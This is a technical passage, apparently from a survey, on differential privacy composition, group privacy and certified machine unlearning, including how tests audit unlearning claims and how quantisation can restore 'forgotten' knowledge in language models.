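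The limit does not have to be Gaussian. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I resolution of the s^2=2k conjecture* (Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni, 2025) characterises all the possible limits, which include Poisson distributions, used to describe counts of rare events. Suppose that each of n releases contains a signal with probability 2/n if a record is present and 1/n if it is absent. As n grows, each release becomes almost uninformative, but the number of signals approaches a Poisson distribution, with mean 2 if the record is present and 1 if it is absent. However large n is, a single signal still doubles the observer's odds that the record is present. A Gaussian approximation fits poorly here because it assumes that the total privacy loss consists of many tiny losses.

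General rules for f-DP also have to cover other ways that programs combine mechanisms. In *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025) represent a mechanism as a table with one row for each of two neighbouring datasets, listing the probability of each output. They prove that these tables are equivalent to trade-off functions, so operations on tables give rules for f-DP. One such operation is a random choice between running a mechanism and publishing pure noise. An observer who can see which happened knows when to ignore the output, but otherwise has to allow for both possibilities. The rules also cover subsampling, where a mechanism runs on a random part of the data, and purification.

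In *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026) solve a case between a single pair (ε, δ) and a whole curve, where each mechanism satisfies two constraints at once, for example (0.3, 0)-DP and (0.15, 0.02)-DP. The worst such mechanism chooses randomly between two surveys, and the observer can see which one it runs. In this example, it runs the survey with ε = 0.3 about a quarter of the time and the one with ε = 0.15 otherwise. Composing 20 of these mechanisms means averaging over how many times each survey runs.

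A simpler approach is to compose each constraint separately and use the stronger result at each false-alarm rate. The resulting bound is valid, but it doesn't use the fact that every mechanism satisfies both constraints. Cadir and colleagues find that it is fairly close for three mechanisms and much too pessimistic for 20. Their exact answer can also be used to approximate f-DP composition, by placing the curve between two simpler curves that each come from a pair of constraints.

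### Fresh noise and earlier outputs

Besides a separate guarantee for each output, all these theorems require the mechanisms' internal randomness to be independent, a condition that Kairouz and colleagues state explicitly.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example publishes its patient count on Monday and Tuesday, each time with Laplace noise of scale 2. Monday's true count is 100. Tuesday's is 101 if a certain patient arrived that day and 100 if he did not. Each published count satisfies pure DP with ε = 0.5. If the noise is drawn independently each day, the two counts together satisfy pure DP with ε = 1 at most.

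Now suppose the software restarts its random-number generator from the same seed and draws the same noise z on both days. The hospital publishes 100 + z and 101 + z if the patient arrived, and 100 + z twice if he did not. The two numbers differ by exactly 1 with probability 1 if his record is included and probability 0 if it is not. No guarantee with δ < 1 can therefore hold for the pair, although each count on its own is as private as before. The proof of basic composition fails because anyone who knows Monday's true count can work out Tuesday's noise from Monday's output.

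Reusing noise is harmless if the hospital is repeating an old answer. A second copy of the same noisy count is post-processing of the first, so it uses less privacy budget than answering the same question with new noise. Using the same noise to hide different quantities is dangerous, and this danger also matters when a company publishes several versions of an unlearned model.

Adaptive composition also requires each mechanism's guarantee to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible list of earlier outputs. Suppose an early release names the subgroup that an analyst will study next, and the next release is that subgroup's mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. If the subgroup contains all 1,000 people, μ = 0.1. If it contains ten people, one person can shift the mean by 0.1, so μ = 10 and the noise hides almost nothing. The company must therefore scale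 the noise to the subgroup's size or refuse subgroups that are too small, even if most possible earlier outputs would have named a large one.

### Group privacy

Composition concerns what several outputs together reveal about one record, unlike group privacy, which concerns what a single output reveals about several records, such as whether a whole family is in the data.

Let D₀ and D_m differ in m records, and change the records one at a time to get a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_m in which each is a neighbour of the next. If M is (ε, δ)-DP, applying the definition twice gives

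Pr[M(D₀) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ B] + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ B] + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ B] + δ(1 + e^ε).

Every further step multiplies the existing terms by e^ε and adds another δ. After m steps, the parameters for the group are mε and

δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For a group of ten, an ε of 0.1 becomes 1 and δ grows by a factor of about 16. For a group of 100, ε becomes 10 and δ grows by a factor of about 209,000, so a δ of 10^−7 for one person becomes about 0.02 for the group. Composition would only multiply δ by the number of mechanisms.

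The ε for a group also lacks the square-root improvement of advanced composition, because a single draw of noise has to hide the combined effect of all the records. If ten patients each add 1 to the hospital's count, which has noise of scale 2, the largest possible loss is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and it occurs whenever the noise is positive, which is half the time. If one patient adds 1 to each of ten counts with fresh noise, the largest possible loss is also 5, but it occurs only when all ten draws are positive, which happens once in 1,024 times.

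For Gaussian DP, Dong and colleagues prove that the parameter for a group of m people is mμ. In the company's release with μ = 0.1, a group of 25 people has μ = 2.5, five times the 0.5 for one person after 25 releases. A request to delete 25 people from a model at once is closer to the group case. Deleting them one after another raises further questions about what the company keeps between deletions.

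### Budgets chosen during use

The theorems so far allow an analyst to choose each mechanism as she goes, but they fix the number of mechanisms and their privacy parameters in advance. She may want to allow more privacy loss on a question after a surprising answer, or stop early if the first results are clear enough. Ryan Rogers, Aaron Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan introduced privacy filters and privacy odometers for these cases in 2016.

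A privacy filter enforces a total budget that is set at the start. It blocks any query that would exceed this budget. For pure DP, the filter only needs to add up the values of ε. The earlier outputs determine the analyst's next choice of ε, so for any fixed outputs that choice is the same under D and D′. The product of ratios in the proof of basic composition is therefore at most e raised to the sum of the ε values used, and the filter keeps that sum within the budget.

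For Gaussian DP, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta showed in 2022 that a filter can add up the squares of μ in the same way. If the company sets a total of μ = 0.5, its budget for the squares is 0.25. After 15 releases at μ = 0.1 it has used 0.15, and it may decide to use the remaining 0.10 for a single, more accurate release with μ = √0.10 ≈ 0.32. The noise in that release has a standard deviation of about 0.0032. Justin Whitehouse and co-authors constructed filters for (ε, δ)-DP that match the advanced composition bound, including its constants.

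A privacy odometer gives a running bound on the total privacy loss, with no preset limit. The bound must remain valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop. This is harder when δ > 0, because she might stop just when the loss is unusually large. If a separate bound after each of 100 queries may fail with probability 10^−5, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10^−3. An odometer has to control all these failures together, so its bound is somewhat larger than one for a stopping point fixed in advance.

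### Interactive mechanisms running at the same time

Some mechanisms answer a series of questions while keeping a private state from one question to the next. For example, a mechanism might draw a secret noisy threshold and then report, for each question, whether a noisy count exceeds it. An analyst can run two such mechanisms at once and use an answer from one to choose her next question to the other. Ordinary adaptive composition doesn't cover this because it assumes each mechanism has finished before the next starts.

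Salil Vadhan and Tianhao Wang studied this problem, called concurrent composition, in 2021 and proved that basic composition still holds for pure DP. Xin Lyu extended the result to (ε, δ)-DP in 2022, and Vadhan and Wanrong Zhang extended it to f-DP in 2023. In each case, the optimal bound is the same as for mechanisms that give a single output.

For a given pair of neighbouring datasets, a simulator can draw one random output at the start and use it to produce all of an interactive mechanism's answers without looking at the data again. Two mechanisms with independent randomness need two such outputs, one for each. The analyst may alternate between the mechanisms in any order, but everything she sees is post-processing of those two outputs, so the ordinary composition bound for the pair applies.

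## Processing a model after data has been unlearned

A company rarely releases a model as the unlearner returned it. It may compress the model to fit on a phone, fine-tune it, or train a smaller model on its outputs. Huang and Canonne prove that such steps preserve the unlearning guarantee. If the pair (A, Ā) is (ε, δ)-unlearning, then so is running A, then Ā, then any deterministic or random map f whose only input is the unlearned model.

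### Proof

The proof is the same as for DP, except that the definition of unlearning supplies the middle step. For a deterministic f and an event B about the processed model,

Pr[f(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) ∈ B] = Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ f⁻¹(B)]

≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ f⁻¹(B)] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[f(Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U))) ∈ B] + δ.

The other direction and random maps follow as before. (The printed proof has the same probability on both sides of the inequality, but the right-hand side should be the reference.)

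Huang and Canonne state the theorem for unlearners that use no stored statistics T(S). The proof doesn't need this restriction, because the unlearner has finished using T(S) before f starts. The proof also doesn't need the unlearner to be lazy.

The last line applies f to the reference as well, so a compressed model should be compared with a compressed retrained model. In Sekhari and colleagues' definition, f is applied to the reference automatically because the reference passes through the unlearner. In certified removal, the reference is the learner's own output, so the company has to state that it now compares with f(A(D∖x)). If the reference were left uncompressed, anyone could tell it apart from the compressed model because only the compressed model would have rounded weights.

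### What a later step may read

The retained data S∖U are the same whether the company trained on S and then deleted U, or never had U. For a given S and U, a step that reads the unlearned model and the retained data is therefore one particular f, and the proof covers it. The same step can weaken a DP guarantee, because DP also has to protect everyone who stays in the dataset. If the company publishes the exact mean of the 999 retained values alongside w′, the guarantee for the person who left is still ε = 0 and δ ≈ 0.0005, but the other 999 people no longer have any DP guarantee.

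The later processing step f must not use the deleted records, the original model or statistics computed from the full dataset. An unlearner that always returns the same fixed model has ε = δ = 0, but if f attaches the stored total of all 1,000 values, the release depends directly on the deleted value. The unlearner may read T(S) because the definition constrains its output, but nothing constrains what f does with T(S).

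| Later step | What it reads besides the unlearned model | Does the guarantee still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights or removing small ones | Nothing | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Training records | Yes, if all are retained or unrelated records |
| Distilling into a smaller model | The inputs that the unlearned model labels | Yes, if the inputs meet the same condition and the smaller model starts afresh |
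| Merging with the original model | The original model | No |
| Choosing settings by validation accuracy | Validation records | Only if the company first removes the deleted records |

Fine-tuning can break these rules by accident. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and a company that reloads these averages from the original training run reintroduces the influence of the deleted records. Reusing input-scaling constants computed from the full dataset has the same effect.

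Merging weakens the unlearning guarantee even in the simple example of the mean. If the company averages w′ with the original w, the deleted value can shift the result by up to 0.0005, half its effect on w. At ε = 0, δ rises from 0.0005 to about 0.02.

A company can easily forget to delete Alice's record from its validation set because it doesn't train on that set. The record can then determine which of two compressed versions of the model the company releases, as in the earlier example of choosing between two public models. If the company removes her record first, the choice depends only on the unlearned model and retained data, so it doesn't weaken the unlearning guarantee. Settings chosen before the deletion can cause the same problem, since a learning rate tuned on the full dataset was chosen using her record.

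The theorem also covers only what the unlearning proof covered. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies the released models and notes that visible iteration counts, running times or aborted runs would need a separate analysis. The theorem does not cover a log of how long a deletion took, for example, because the log is not post-processing of the model.

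### Deleting again from a processed model

An unlearner followed by f generally loses the useful property of being lazy, because it returns f(A(S)) instead of A(S) when there is nothing to delete. This matters once somebody requests another deletion, because the guarantee for Ā applies to models that come from the learner, not to compressed versions of them.

Suppose the company rounds w′ to two decimals, gets 0.52, and discards the unrounded number. Bob, whose value is 0.3, then asks for deletion. The usual rule gives

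(999 × 0.52 − 0.3) / 998 = 0.520220…

If the company publishes this with all its digits, an observer can multiply it by 998 to get 519.18. Multiplying a two-decimal number by 999 always gives a multiple of 9.99, and the next multiple above 519.18 is 519.48. The difference is 0.3, Bob's exact value. The noise affects only which multiple of 0.01 the company started from, so it no longer hides Bob's value.

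The company can avoid this by keeping the unrounded w′ as hidden state, deleting Bob's value from it, and rounding the result before publishing. Otherwise it has to prove a new guarantee for a pipeline that starts from rounded models. Huang and Canonne's bound for repeated deletions relies on laziness at this step.

### Noisy fine-tuning as an unlearning algorithm

Fine-tuning on retained data preserves a guarantee the model already has, but fine-tuning the original model does not create one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested original models fine-tuned this way and found that any valid ε would have to be large.

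*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) treats the deleted records as private and the retained data as public. Each fine-tuning step is then post-processing of the original model, and adding noise to the step can strengthen the guarantee through amplification. The guarantee is relative to the same noisy procedure applied to a retrained model, so it doesn't ensure the accuracy of ordinary retraining.

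Let x̂ be the list of the original model's parameters, and let clip(v, C) shorten a vector v to length C if it is longer. In the main version of the method, called gradient clipping, the unlearner computes

x₀ = clip(x̂, C₀),

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ · (clip(g_t, C₁) + λx_t) + ξ_t

for T steps. Here g_t is the gradient of the loss on retained data, γ is the learning rate, and λ sets the weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero. The noise ξ_t is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every parameter.

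The proof follows two runs, one from the original model and one from the retrained model. After the first clipping they are at most 2C₀ apart. Without weight decay, each step can add at most 2γC₁ to the distance, because both clipped gradients have length at most C₁. The noise therefore has to hide a total distance of at most

2C₀ + 2γC₁T.

Each draw of noise can hide part of this distance. Hiding a part of length a adds qa²/(2σ²) to the privacy loss under Rényi DP, where q is a parameter of that definition. Because the cost grows with the square of a, it is cheapest to divide the distance equally among the T steps. Converting the total to (ε, δ) gives a sufficient noise level:

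σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

This argument makes no assumption about the loss function or about how the company trained the original model. Earlier certified methods for neural networks needed a smooth loss, and most also needed a known bound on how fast its gradient can change, which is rarely available for a modern network. Koloskova and colleagues need the clipping, fresh noise, and an optimiser without memory during the noisy steps. (The formula above also requires ε < 3 ln(1/δ).)

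The simplest alternative is output perturbation, which clips the original model and adds all the noise at once. For ε = 1, δ = 10^−5 and C₀ = 1, it needs noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 in every parameter. With C₁ = 1 and γ = 0.01, gradient clipping needs about 2.0 per step over 100 steps. Those 100 draws add up to a standard deviation of about 20 if nothing counteracts them, so gradient clipping helps only if the gradient steps between draws undo enough of the damage the noise does to the model.

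Weight decay multiplies the distance between the two runs by 1 − γλ at each step, so the effect of the starting point shrinks exponentially. But weight decay also erases what the original model learned. In one reported setting, γλ = 0.5, so 11 steps shrink the original parameters to 1/2,048 of their clipped size.

A second version, model clipping, shortens the whole parameter vector to length at most C₂ after each gradient step and then adds noise. Any two models are then at most 2C₂ apart before the noise, so each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1. The Gaussian DP formula for δ(ε) with μ = 2C₂/σ gives this factor. For ε = 1 and σ = C₂ it is about 0.51, and 18 steps bring δ from 1 to below 10^−5.

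### Experiments and a problem with the noise

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the training data from two small image classifiers, one with about 4,000 parameters for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one with 20,000 for the photographs of CIFAR-10. They set ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5. After fewer than 100 noisy steps they switched to ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, which the post-processing theorem allows. On CIFAR-10 they counted the passes through the data (epochs) needed to reach a given accuracy:

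| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test that trained and unlearned only the last layers of ResNet-18, a larger network whose other layers came from public data. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, gradient clipping reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs and retraining in 34. A model trained with DP never exceeded 20% within 50 epochs, even though it had a much weaker target of ε = 50 and had to cover the deletion of only 0.5% of the data. This is because DP training relies on group privacy, which must hide a whole group of records without knowing which ones people will ask to delete.

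However, the noise levels the paper lists for gradient clipping are too small for ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5 under its own theorem. One MNIST setting has a single noisy step with C₀ = 0.01, C₁ = 100, γ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.0283. The two runs can be about 0.04 apart before the noise, so μ is about 1.41. This gives δ ≈ 0.29 at ε = 1, or ε ≈ 6.6 at δ = 10^−5. The CIFAR-10 settings have the same problem. When ε falls from 1 to 0.1, the listed noise grows by a factor of 3.2, but the formula above requires a factor of 10.

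The listed settings for model clipping also look too weak. For σ = C₂ the paper lists six steps, which are enough only if unlisted initial noise had already reduced δ to about 0.0006. Output perturbation received the full noise for ε = 1, so the comparison favours the new methods. The proof is unaffected, but the accuracy figures for gradient clipping were obtained under a weaker guarantee than the paper states.

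### Can noisy fine-tuning beat retraining?

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the method can save much work at a small ε. The proof uses only one fact about the two starting models, that clipping keeps them within 2C₀ of each other, so the guarantee also holds between the original model and a model with random parameters.

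Suppose that noisy fine-tuning from the original model, with ε = 1, misses a target accuracy 10% of the time. Starting from random parameters, it then misses the target at most about 27% of the time, since e × 0.1 ≈ 0.27. Later fine-tuning is post-processing, so the same factor of e applies after it. Starting from random parameters is a form of retraining, so retraining can be nearly as fast as unlearning. Dolgova and Stich caution that this is not a strict impossibility result, because a slightly lower chance of success might take far less time to reach. At ε = 6.6 the factor is about 700, which is too large to support the argument, and this may be why Koloskova and colleagues still saw savings.

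The noise harms larger networks more because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a small vision transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

One method divides the parameters into blocks and runs the noisy steps on one block at a time. The noise per parameter stays the same and the Rényi losses of the blocks add up, but each step disturbs only part of the model. With four blocks and ε = 50, accuracy fell to about 42% during the noisy phase and then recovered to about 90%. In a test that deleted a whole class from MNIST at ε = 75, the block method kept 88% test accuracy, compared with 14% for the standard method.

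The other change replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. The estimate comes from training ten pairs of models, each pair with the same random seed, one model on the original data and one with some records replaced. The guarantee then depends on the true distance staying below the estimate. Ten pairs are weak evidence for this, because even if all ten distances fall below the estimate, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of exceeding it is 26%, whereas δ is 10^−5. If the true distance is twice the estimate, the company doesn't have to run the unlearning again, but it must report four times the Rényi loss.

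This calibration also conflicts with the checklist, because it sets the noise using an estimate that comes from training on data that include the deleted records. Dolgova and Stich choose their other settings on held-out retained data, as the checklist requires.

The large values of ε are a bigger problem. At ε = 50, the guarantee allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, and the reported value for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 is ε = 165,000. The guarantees are formally valid under the stated condition, but they rule out almost nothing an observer might learn.

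### Noise fitted to the deleted record

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, reduce the noise in a different way. A typical record affects a model much less than the worst possible record, so they base the amount of noise on the record being deleted.

For smooth convex losses and training without noise, the method adds up the size of each record's gradient over the training run, giving less weight to early steps if later ones shrink their effect, and stores one total per record. When someone requests a deletion, the unlearner runs a few noisy steps on the retained data, with σ proportional to that record's total. Convexity takes the place of clipping here, because gradient steps on a smooth convex loss, with a suitable learning rate, never increase the distance between two models. In experiments that predicted depth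 from images, the noise required for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between records.

The guarantee applies to one dataset and deletion, and both sides of the comparison use the same σ, so it doesn't cover what σ itself reveals. If a company publishes its noise level along with the model, an unusually high value suggests that the person whose data was deleted had an unusual record. Benarroch and colleagues leave this out of their main analysis and calculate the privacy loss from disclosing σ separately. A company that uses their method should keep σ secret or include that loss in its stated guarantee. Keeping σ secret may not be enough if observers can estimate it from the released model.

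## Using post-processing to test an unlearning claim

If an unlearned model and the retraining reference are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, they remain so after the same fixed map is applied to both. A tester can therefore refute a claimed guarantee by finding one map whose results are easier to tell apart than the claimed ε and δ allow.

### From a test to a bound on ε

Suppose a company has deleted Alice's photograph from an image classifier. A tester shows the photograph to a model and notes its confidence in the correct label. Let B be the event "confidence above 90%", with probability P after unlearning and Q after retraining. The definition requires P ≤ e^ε · Q + δ, so

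ε ≥ ln((P − δ)/Q).

If P = 0.6, Q = 0.2 and δ = 0, then ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. A company that claims ε = 0.5 must be wrong, because P could then be at most about 0.33. The opposite event, "confidence of 90% or less", has probabilities 0.4 and 0.8 and gives only ε ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.7. The tester can use whichever event gives the larger bound.

The map can use Alice's photograph because the tester shows the photograph to both models and so applies the same map to each. A company must not use deleted records when it processes a model for release, because the reference pipeline never had those records and could not apply the same map.

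### Why tests need many training runs

P and Q are probabilities over the randomness of training and unlearning. A tester can't estimate P and Q well from one model of each kind, since even two retrained models can give different outputs for Alice's photograph. The tester has to repeat both procedures many times and account for sampling error.

The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for an unknown probability that is valid for any number of runs. To be safe, the tester puts the lower limit for P and the upper limit for Q into the formula. If the observed frequencies are exactly 60% and 20%, the results at 95% confidence are:

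| Runs of each kind | P is at least | Q is at most | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.56 | none |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

Large values of ε are much harder to demonstrate. To show that ε is at least 10, the tester needs an event about 22,000 times as likely on one side as on the other. In tests on very small models, Sarmasarkar and colleagues could not get a lower bound on ε above about 10.2 from this method, even with 200,000 samples and no errors.

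A tester who has only the company's one released model can still refute a claim if the event is very rare after retraining. Suppose she chooses the event in advance, retrains 3,000 times and never sees it. She can then be 95% confident that Q is below 0.001. If it is, and the claim of ε = 1 with negligible δ is true, the released model has at most a 0.27% chance of showing the event. But 3,000 retraining runs are practical only for small models.

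Many published evaluations use much weaker tests. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, found that the most common one was a simple classifier that guesses from a model's loss whether a record was in the deleted set. Researchers usually reported its average accuracy, which can hide a serious leak. Suppose a test flags 1% of unlearned models and 0.01% of retrained ones. Its average accuracy is only 50.5%, but it shows that ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6.

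Some methods that passed the simple test failed stronger ones. The strongest test that Grimes and colleagues describe trains 256 models and runs the unlearning algorithm 10,000 times on each, more than 2.5 million runs in all. They recommend a version that needs only one unlearning run but is less sensitive.

In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) reduce the computing time differently. A standard attack took about 4.8 GPU hours per record because it trained hundreds of extra models. Gu, He and Chen train only two and observe how each responds to flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the record, which cuts the time by 88%. They also test the retained records and find that some unlearning methods increase the risk to people who never asked for deletion. However, their criterion leaves out δ, so a correct (ε, δ)-DP algorithm could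 fail it when false alarms are very rare.

### An audit with thousands of guesses per run

Sarmasarkar and colleagues get more evidence from each run by guessing about many records at once. For the image dataset CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 candidate images, 10% of the training data. In each run they train on the other images plus a random half of the candidates, then ask the algorithm to unlearn that half. The auditor sees only the unlearned model and guesses which candidates it had trained on. He guesses on 3,000 images and skips the 1,500 he is least sure about. He learns what to look for from fifty separate runs and is scored on ten more.

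The auditor does not need a retrained model. The retraining reference is a model trained on none of the candidates, so it is the same whichever half the run used. If every unlearned model is within ε of that reference, any two of them are within 2ε of each other (for δ = 0, the only case tested). The chance of a high score is therefore at most e^(2ε) times the chance from blind guessing.

The audit covered four methods, none of which has a valid certificate for these networks. One fine-tunes on the retained data. Another, gradient ascent, first raises the loss on the deleted data. A third alternates between the two. The fourth, a Hessian-based method, estimates the effect of the deleted records from second derivatives of the loss, subtracts that effect and adds noise. In the table, "random" means that the candidates were a random sample, and "by class" means that they came largely from classes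 of their own.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, random | Lower bound on ε, by class |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 |
| Alternating | about 100 | 0 to 66, depending on settings |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.5 | 86 |

These large bounds came from guesses that were far from perfect. By the audit's formula, a bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% correct guesses, and a bound of 80 to about 66%. The probability of getting 71% of 3,000 images right by blind guessing is only about e^−285, so a modest advantage on each image adds up to a very large ε for the whole request.

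The bounds also don't rank the methods by their true ε. The auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, and once those are fixed, fine-tuning and gradient ascent involve no further randomness. No finite ε can hold for them unless they happen to produce exactly the same model each time. Their bounds measure how much of the difference the auditor could detect. On a small text model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the auditor detected almost nothing after gradient ascent and reported a bound of 0.17. Gradient ascent had a bound of about 80 on images, so the low figure is not evidence of a guarantee.

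The proof for the Hessian-based method assumes a convex loss, but this network's loss is not convex. Adding more noise lowered the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and then to 0.20, while test accuracy fell from 51% to 42% and then to 19%.

Two certified methods did much better. The bound was about zero at every setting for Koloskova and colleagues' model clipping, which shortens the parameter vector and adds noise. The audit did not cover their gradient clipping, whose listed noise levels are too small. The bounds were also small for rewind-to-delete, which returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains on the retained data and adds noise. But its proof requires a slow form of training that left the original model with only about 4% accuracy, so that model had probably learned little about any image.

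The result for model clipping is weaker evidence than it seems. The auditor could not guess single images because of the noise, and instead had to identify which three of six large groups the run had used. With only 20 possible answers, the audit's formula would give a lower bound on ε of about 3.2 even if the auditor guessed correctly in 100 out of 100 runs. The audit could therefore have refuted a claim of ε = 1, but not ε = 10 or ε = 100,000, which were also among the settings.

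A low bound can come from good unlearning, a weak test or a conservative proof, and the audit alone cannot show which. In two simple convex problems, where testing is easiest, audits of a certified ε of 5 gave lower bounds of only 1.45 and 0.29. Passing a test cannot prove a guarantee, because another map might still distinguish the models.

### Deleted images with added noise

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look for traces of deleted images by adding random noise too faint for people to notice and comparing how often the unlearned and retrained models still give the correct label. They measure "residual knowledge" as the ratio of the two rates. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the altered images more often than the retrained model does.

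In their main experiment, they deleted half of the training images of one CIFAR-10 class. Fine-tuning on the retained data left ratios close to those of the original model. The results below are for noisy fine-tuning, which is certified under suitable assumptions, and for RURK, their own uncertified method, which penalises a model for recognising noisy copies of deleted images.

| Model | Errors on deleted images | Errors with the most added noise |
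|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 17% |
| Retrained | 10% | 27% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 14% | 91% |
| RURK | 11% | 62% |

Both methods look close to retraining without added noise, but with noise they make far more errors than the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues consider too many errors more tolerable than too few, since the model has lost the ability to recognise the images. But (ε, δ)-unlearning applies in both directions, and an observer can also use an unusually high error rate to tell that the model was not retrained. The experiments had only three trials, which is too few to derive a bound on ε from such differences.

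For individual images, the ratio was above 1 for about 7% of the deleted images after noisy fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment, it was above 1 for 48% with another method they describe as certified, which treats the network as approximately linear. These shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. The retrained model can't serve as one, because its ratio is 1 only when they compare it with itself. Even two independently retrained models would each do better than the other on some images.

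Hsu and colleagues also argue that certified models inevitably disagree on altered images. Their proof treats an upper limit on the probability of a large difference as the actual probability. Two identical distributions are a counterexample, since they satisfy the definition for any ε and δ, including ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, but every event is equally likely under both. Altering an image and recording the model's answer is post-processing, so a valid certificate already covers it. The experiments applied certified methods to deep networks that do not meet the assumptions of the methods' proofs, such as a unique best model, so the results do not contradict the theorem.

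### Quantised language models

Most unlearning methods for large language models have no certificate, so the post-processing theorem has no guarantee to preserve. Even an ordinary step before release can undo their apparent success. One such step is quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to a few levels to save memory.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that a model retained 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books after unlearning, but about 89% after the unlearned model was quantised. The unlearning method raised the loss on the books while keeping the model's behaviour on other text close to the original.

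Rounding can undo unlearning because the changes to the weights are often tiny. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect by the gap between neighbouring rounding levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so if the weights range from −0.08 to 0.08, the levels are 0.01 apart. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0320. Both values round to 0.03, so the change disappears. A shift of 0.0008 survives only if it crosses the midpoint between two levels, which happens for about 8% of weights if they are spread evenly.

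*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that two standard unlearning methods moved only 0.7% and 0.9% of the updated weights by at least half the distance between rounding levels. (Somewhat more changes may have survived rounding, since a smaller change can also cross a midpoint between levels.) The unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the original after both are rounded.

The rounded model is computed from the unlearned one, so the information it reveals was already in the full-precision weights, and the earlier tests missed it. Rounding does not need access to the deleted text, but some quantisation methods choose their levels using a small calibration set, which must not contain deleted records.

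Several fixes make the weight changes from unlearning large enough to survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* concentrates them in selected layers. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and puts the changes into small added matrices. On the same books benchmark, this moved a privacy-leakage score after 4-bit rounding from −25.68 to −5.86, where 0 is ideal. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting mostly survives 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, though the 4-bit model is less useful in general.

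*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results after 4-bit rounding. The score for remaining knowledge of deleted books fell by about 5 points to 25, but the score for deleted news articles rose by about 9 points to 29. A method that does well on both has still passed only one kind of test, and the paper cites a growing number of studies that recover "forgotten" knowledge with other simple steps.

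Recovered knowledge does not always mean that unlearning failed. A model retrained without a famous novel may still describe its plot because the training data includes reviews. The 89% figure therefore needs to be compared with the figure for a retrained model quantised in the same way. Only knowledge recovered from the unlearned model but not from the retrained one counts against an unlearning claim.

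If a company fine-tunes an unlearned model on unrelated text and old knowledge returns, a model retrained without the deleted data should get the same fine-tuning for comparison. If the new text includes the deleted material, both models will learn it, and the test is whether the unlearned model learns it faster. Hsu and colleagues made this comparison with image classifiers. One uncertified method came close to retraining on standard accuracy measures, but its model relearned the deleted images in a single pass through the data, while the retrained model needed about 17 passes.

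## Unlearning when the original model is already public

A company usually publishes its model before anyone asks it to delete a record. By the time it releases an unlearned model, other people may have copies of the original. The unlearning guarantee covers only the unlearned model, and in the worst case, comparing it with the original reveals the deleted record exactly.

This happens in the running example. The company publishes w, the noisy mean of 1,000 values. A person with value x asks for deletion, so the company publishes w′ = (1000w − x)/999. Anyone who has both numbers can solve for her value:

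x = 1000w − 999w′.

If w = 0.5132 and x = 0.3, then w′ is 512.9/999, or about 0.513413, and the observer computes 513.2 − 512.9 = 0.3. The noise cancels because both numbers contain the same draw z. Even if the company rounds both numbers to four decimals, the observer gets x to within 0.1.

On its own, w′ meets the unlearning definition almost perfectly, and w gave the person a DP guarantee of μ = 0.1. An observer who sees only w can learn little about her value, even if they know all the others, but an observer who sees both w and w′ can work it out exactly without knowing any of the others.

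### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

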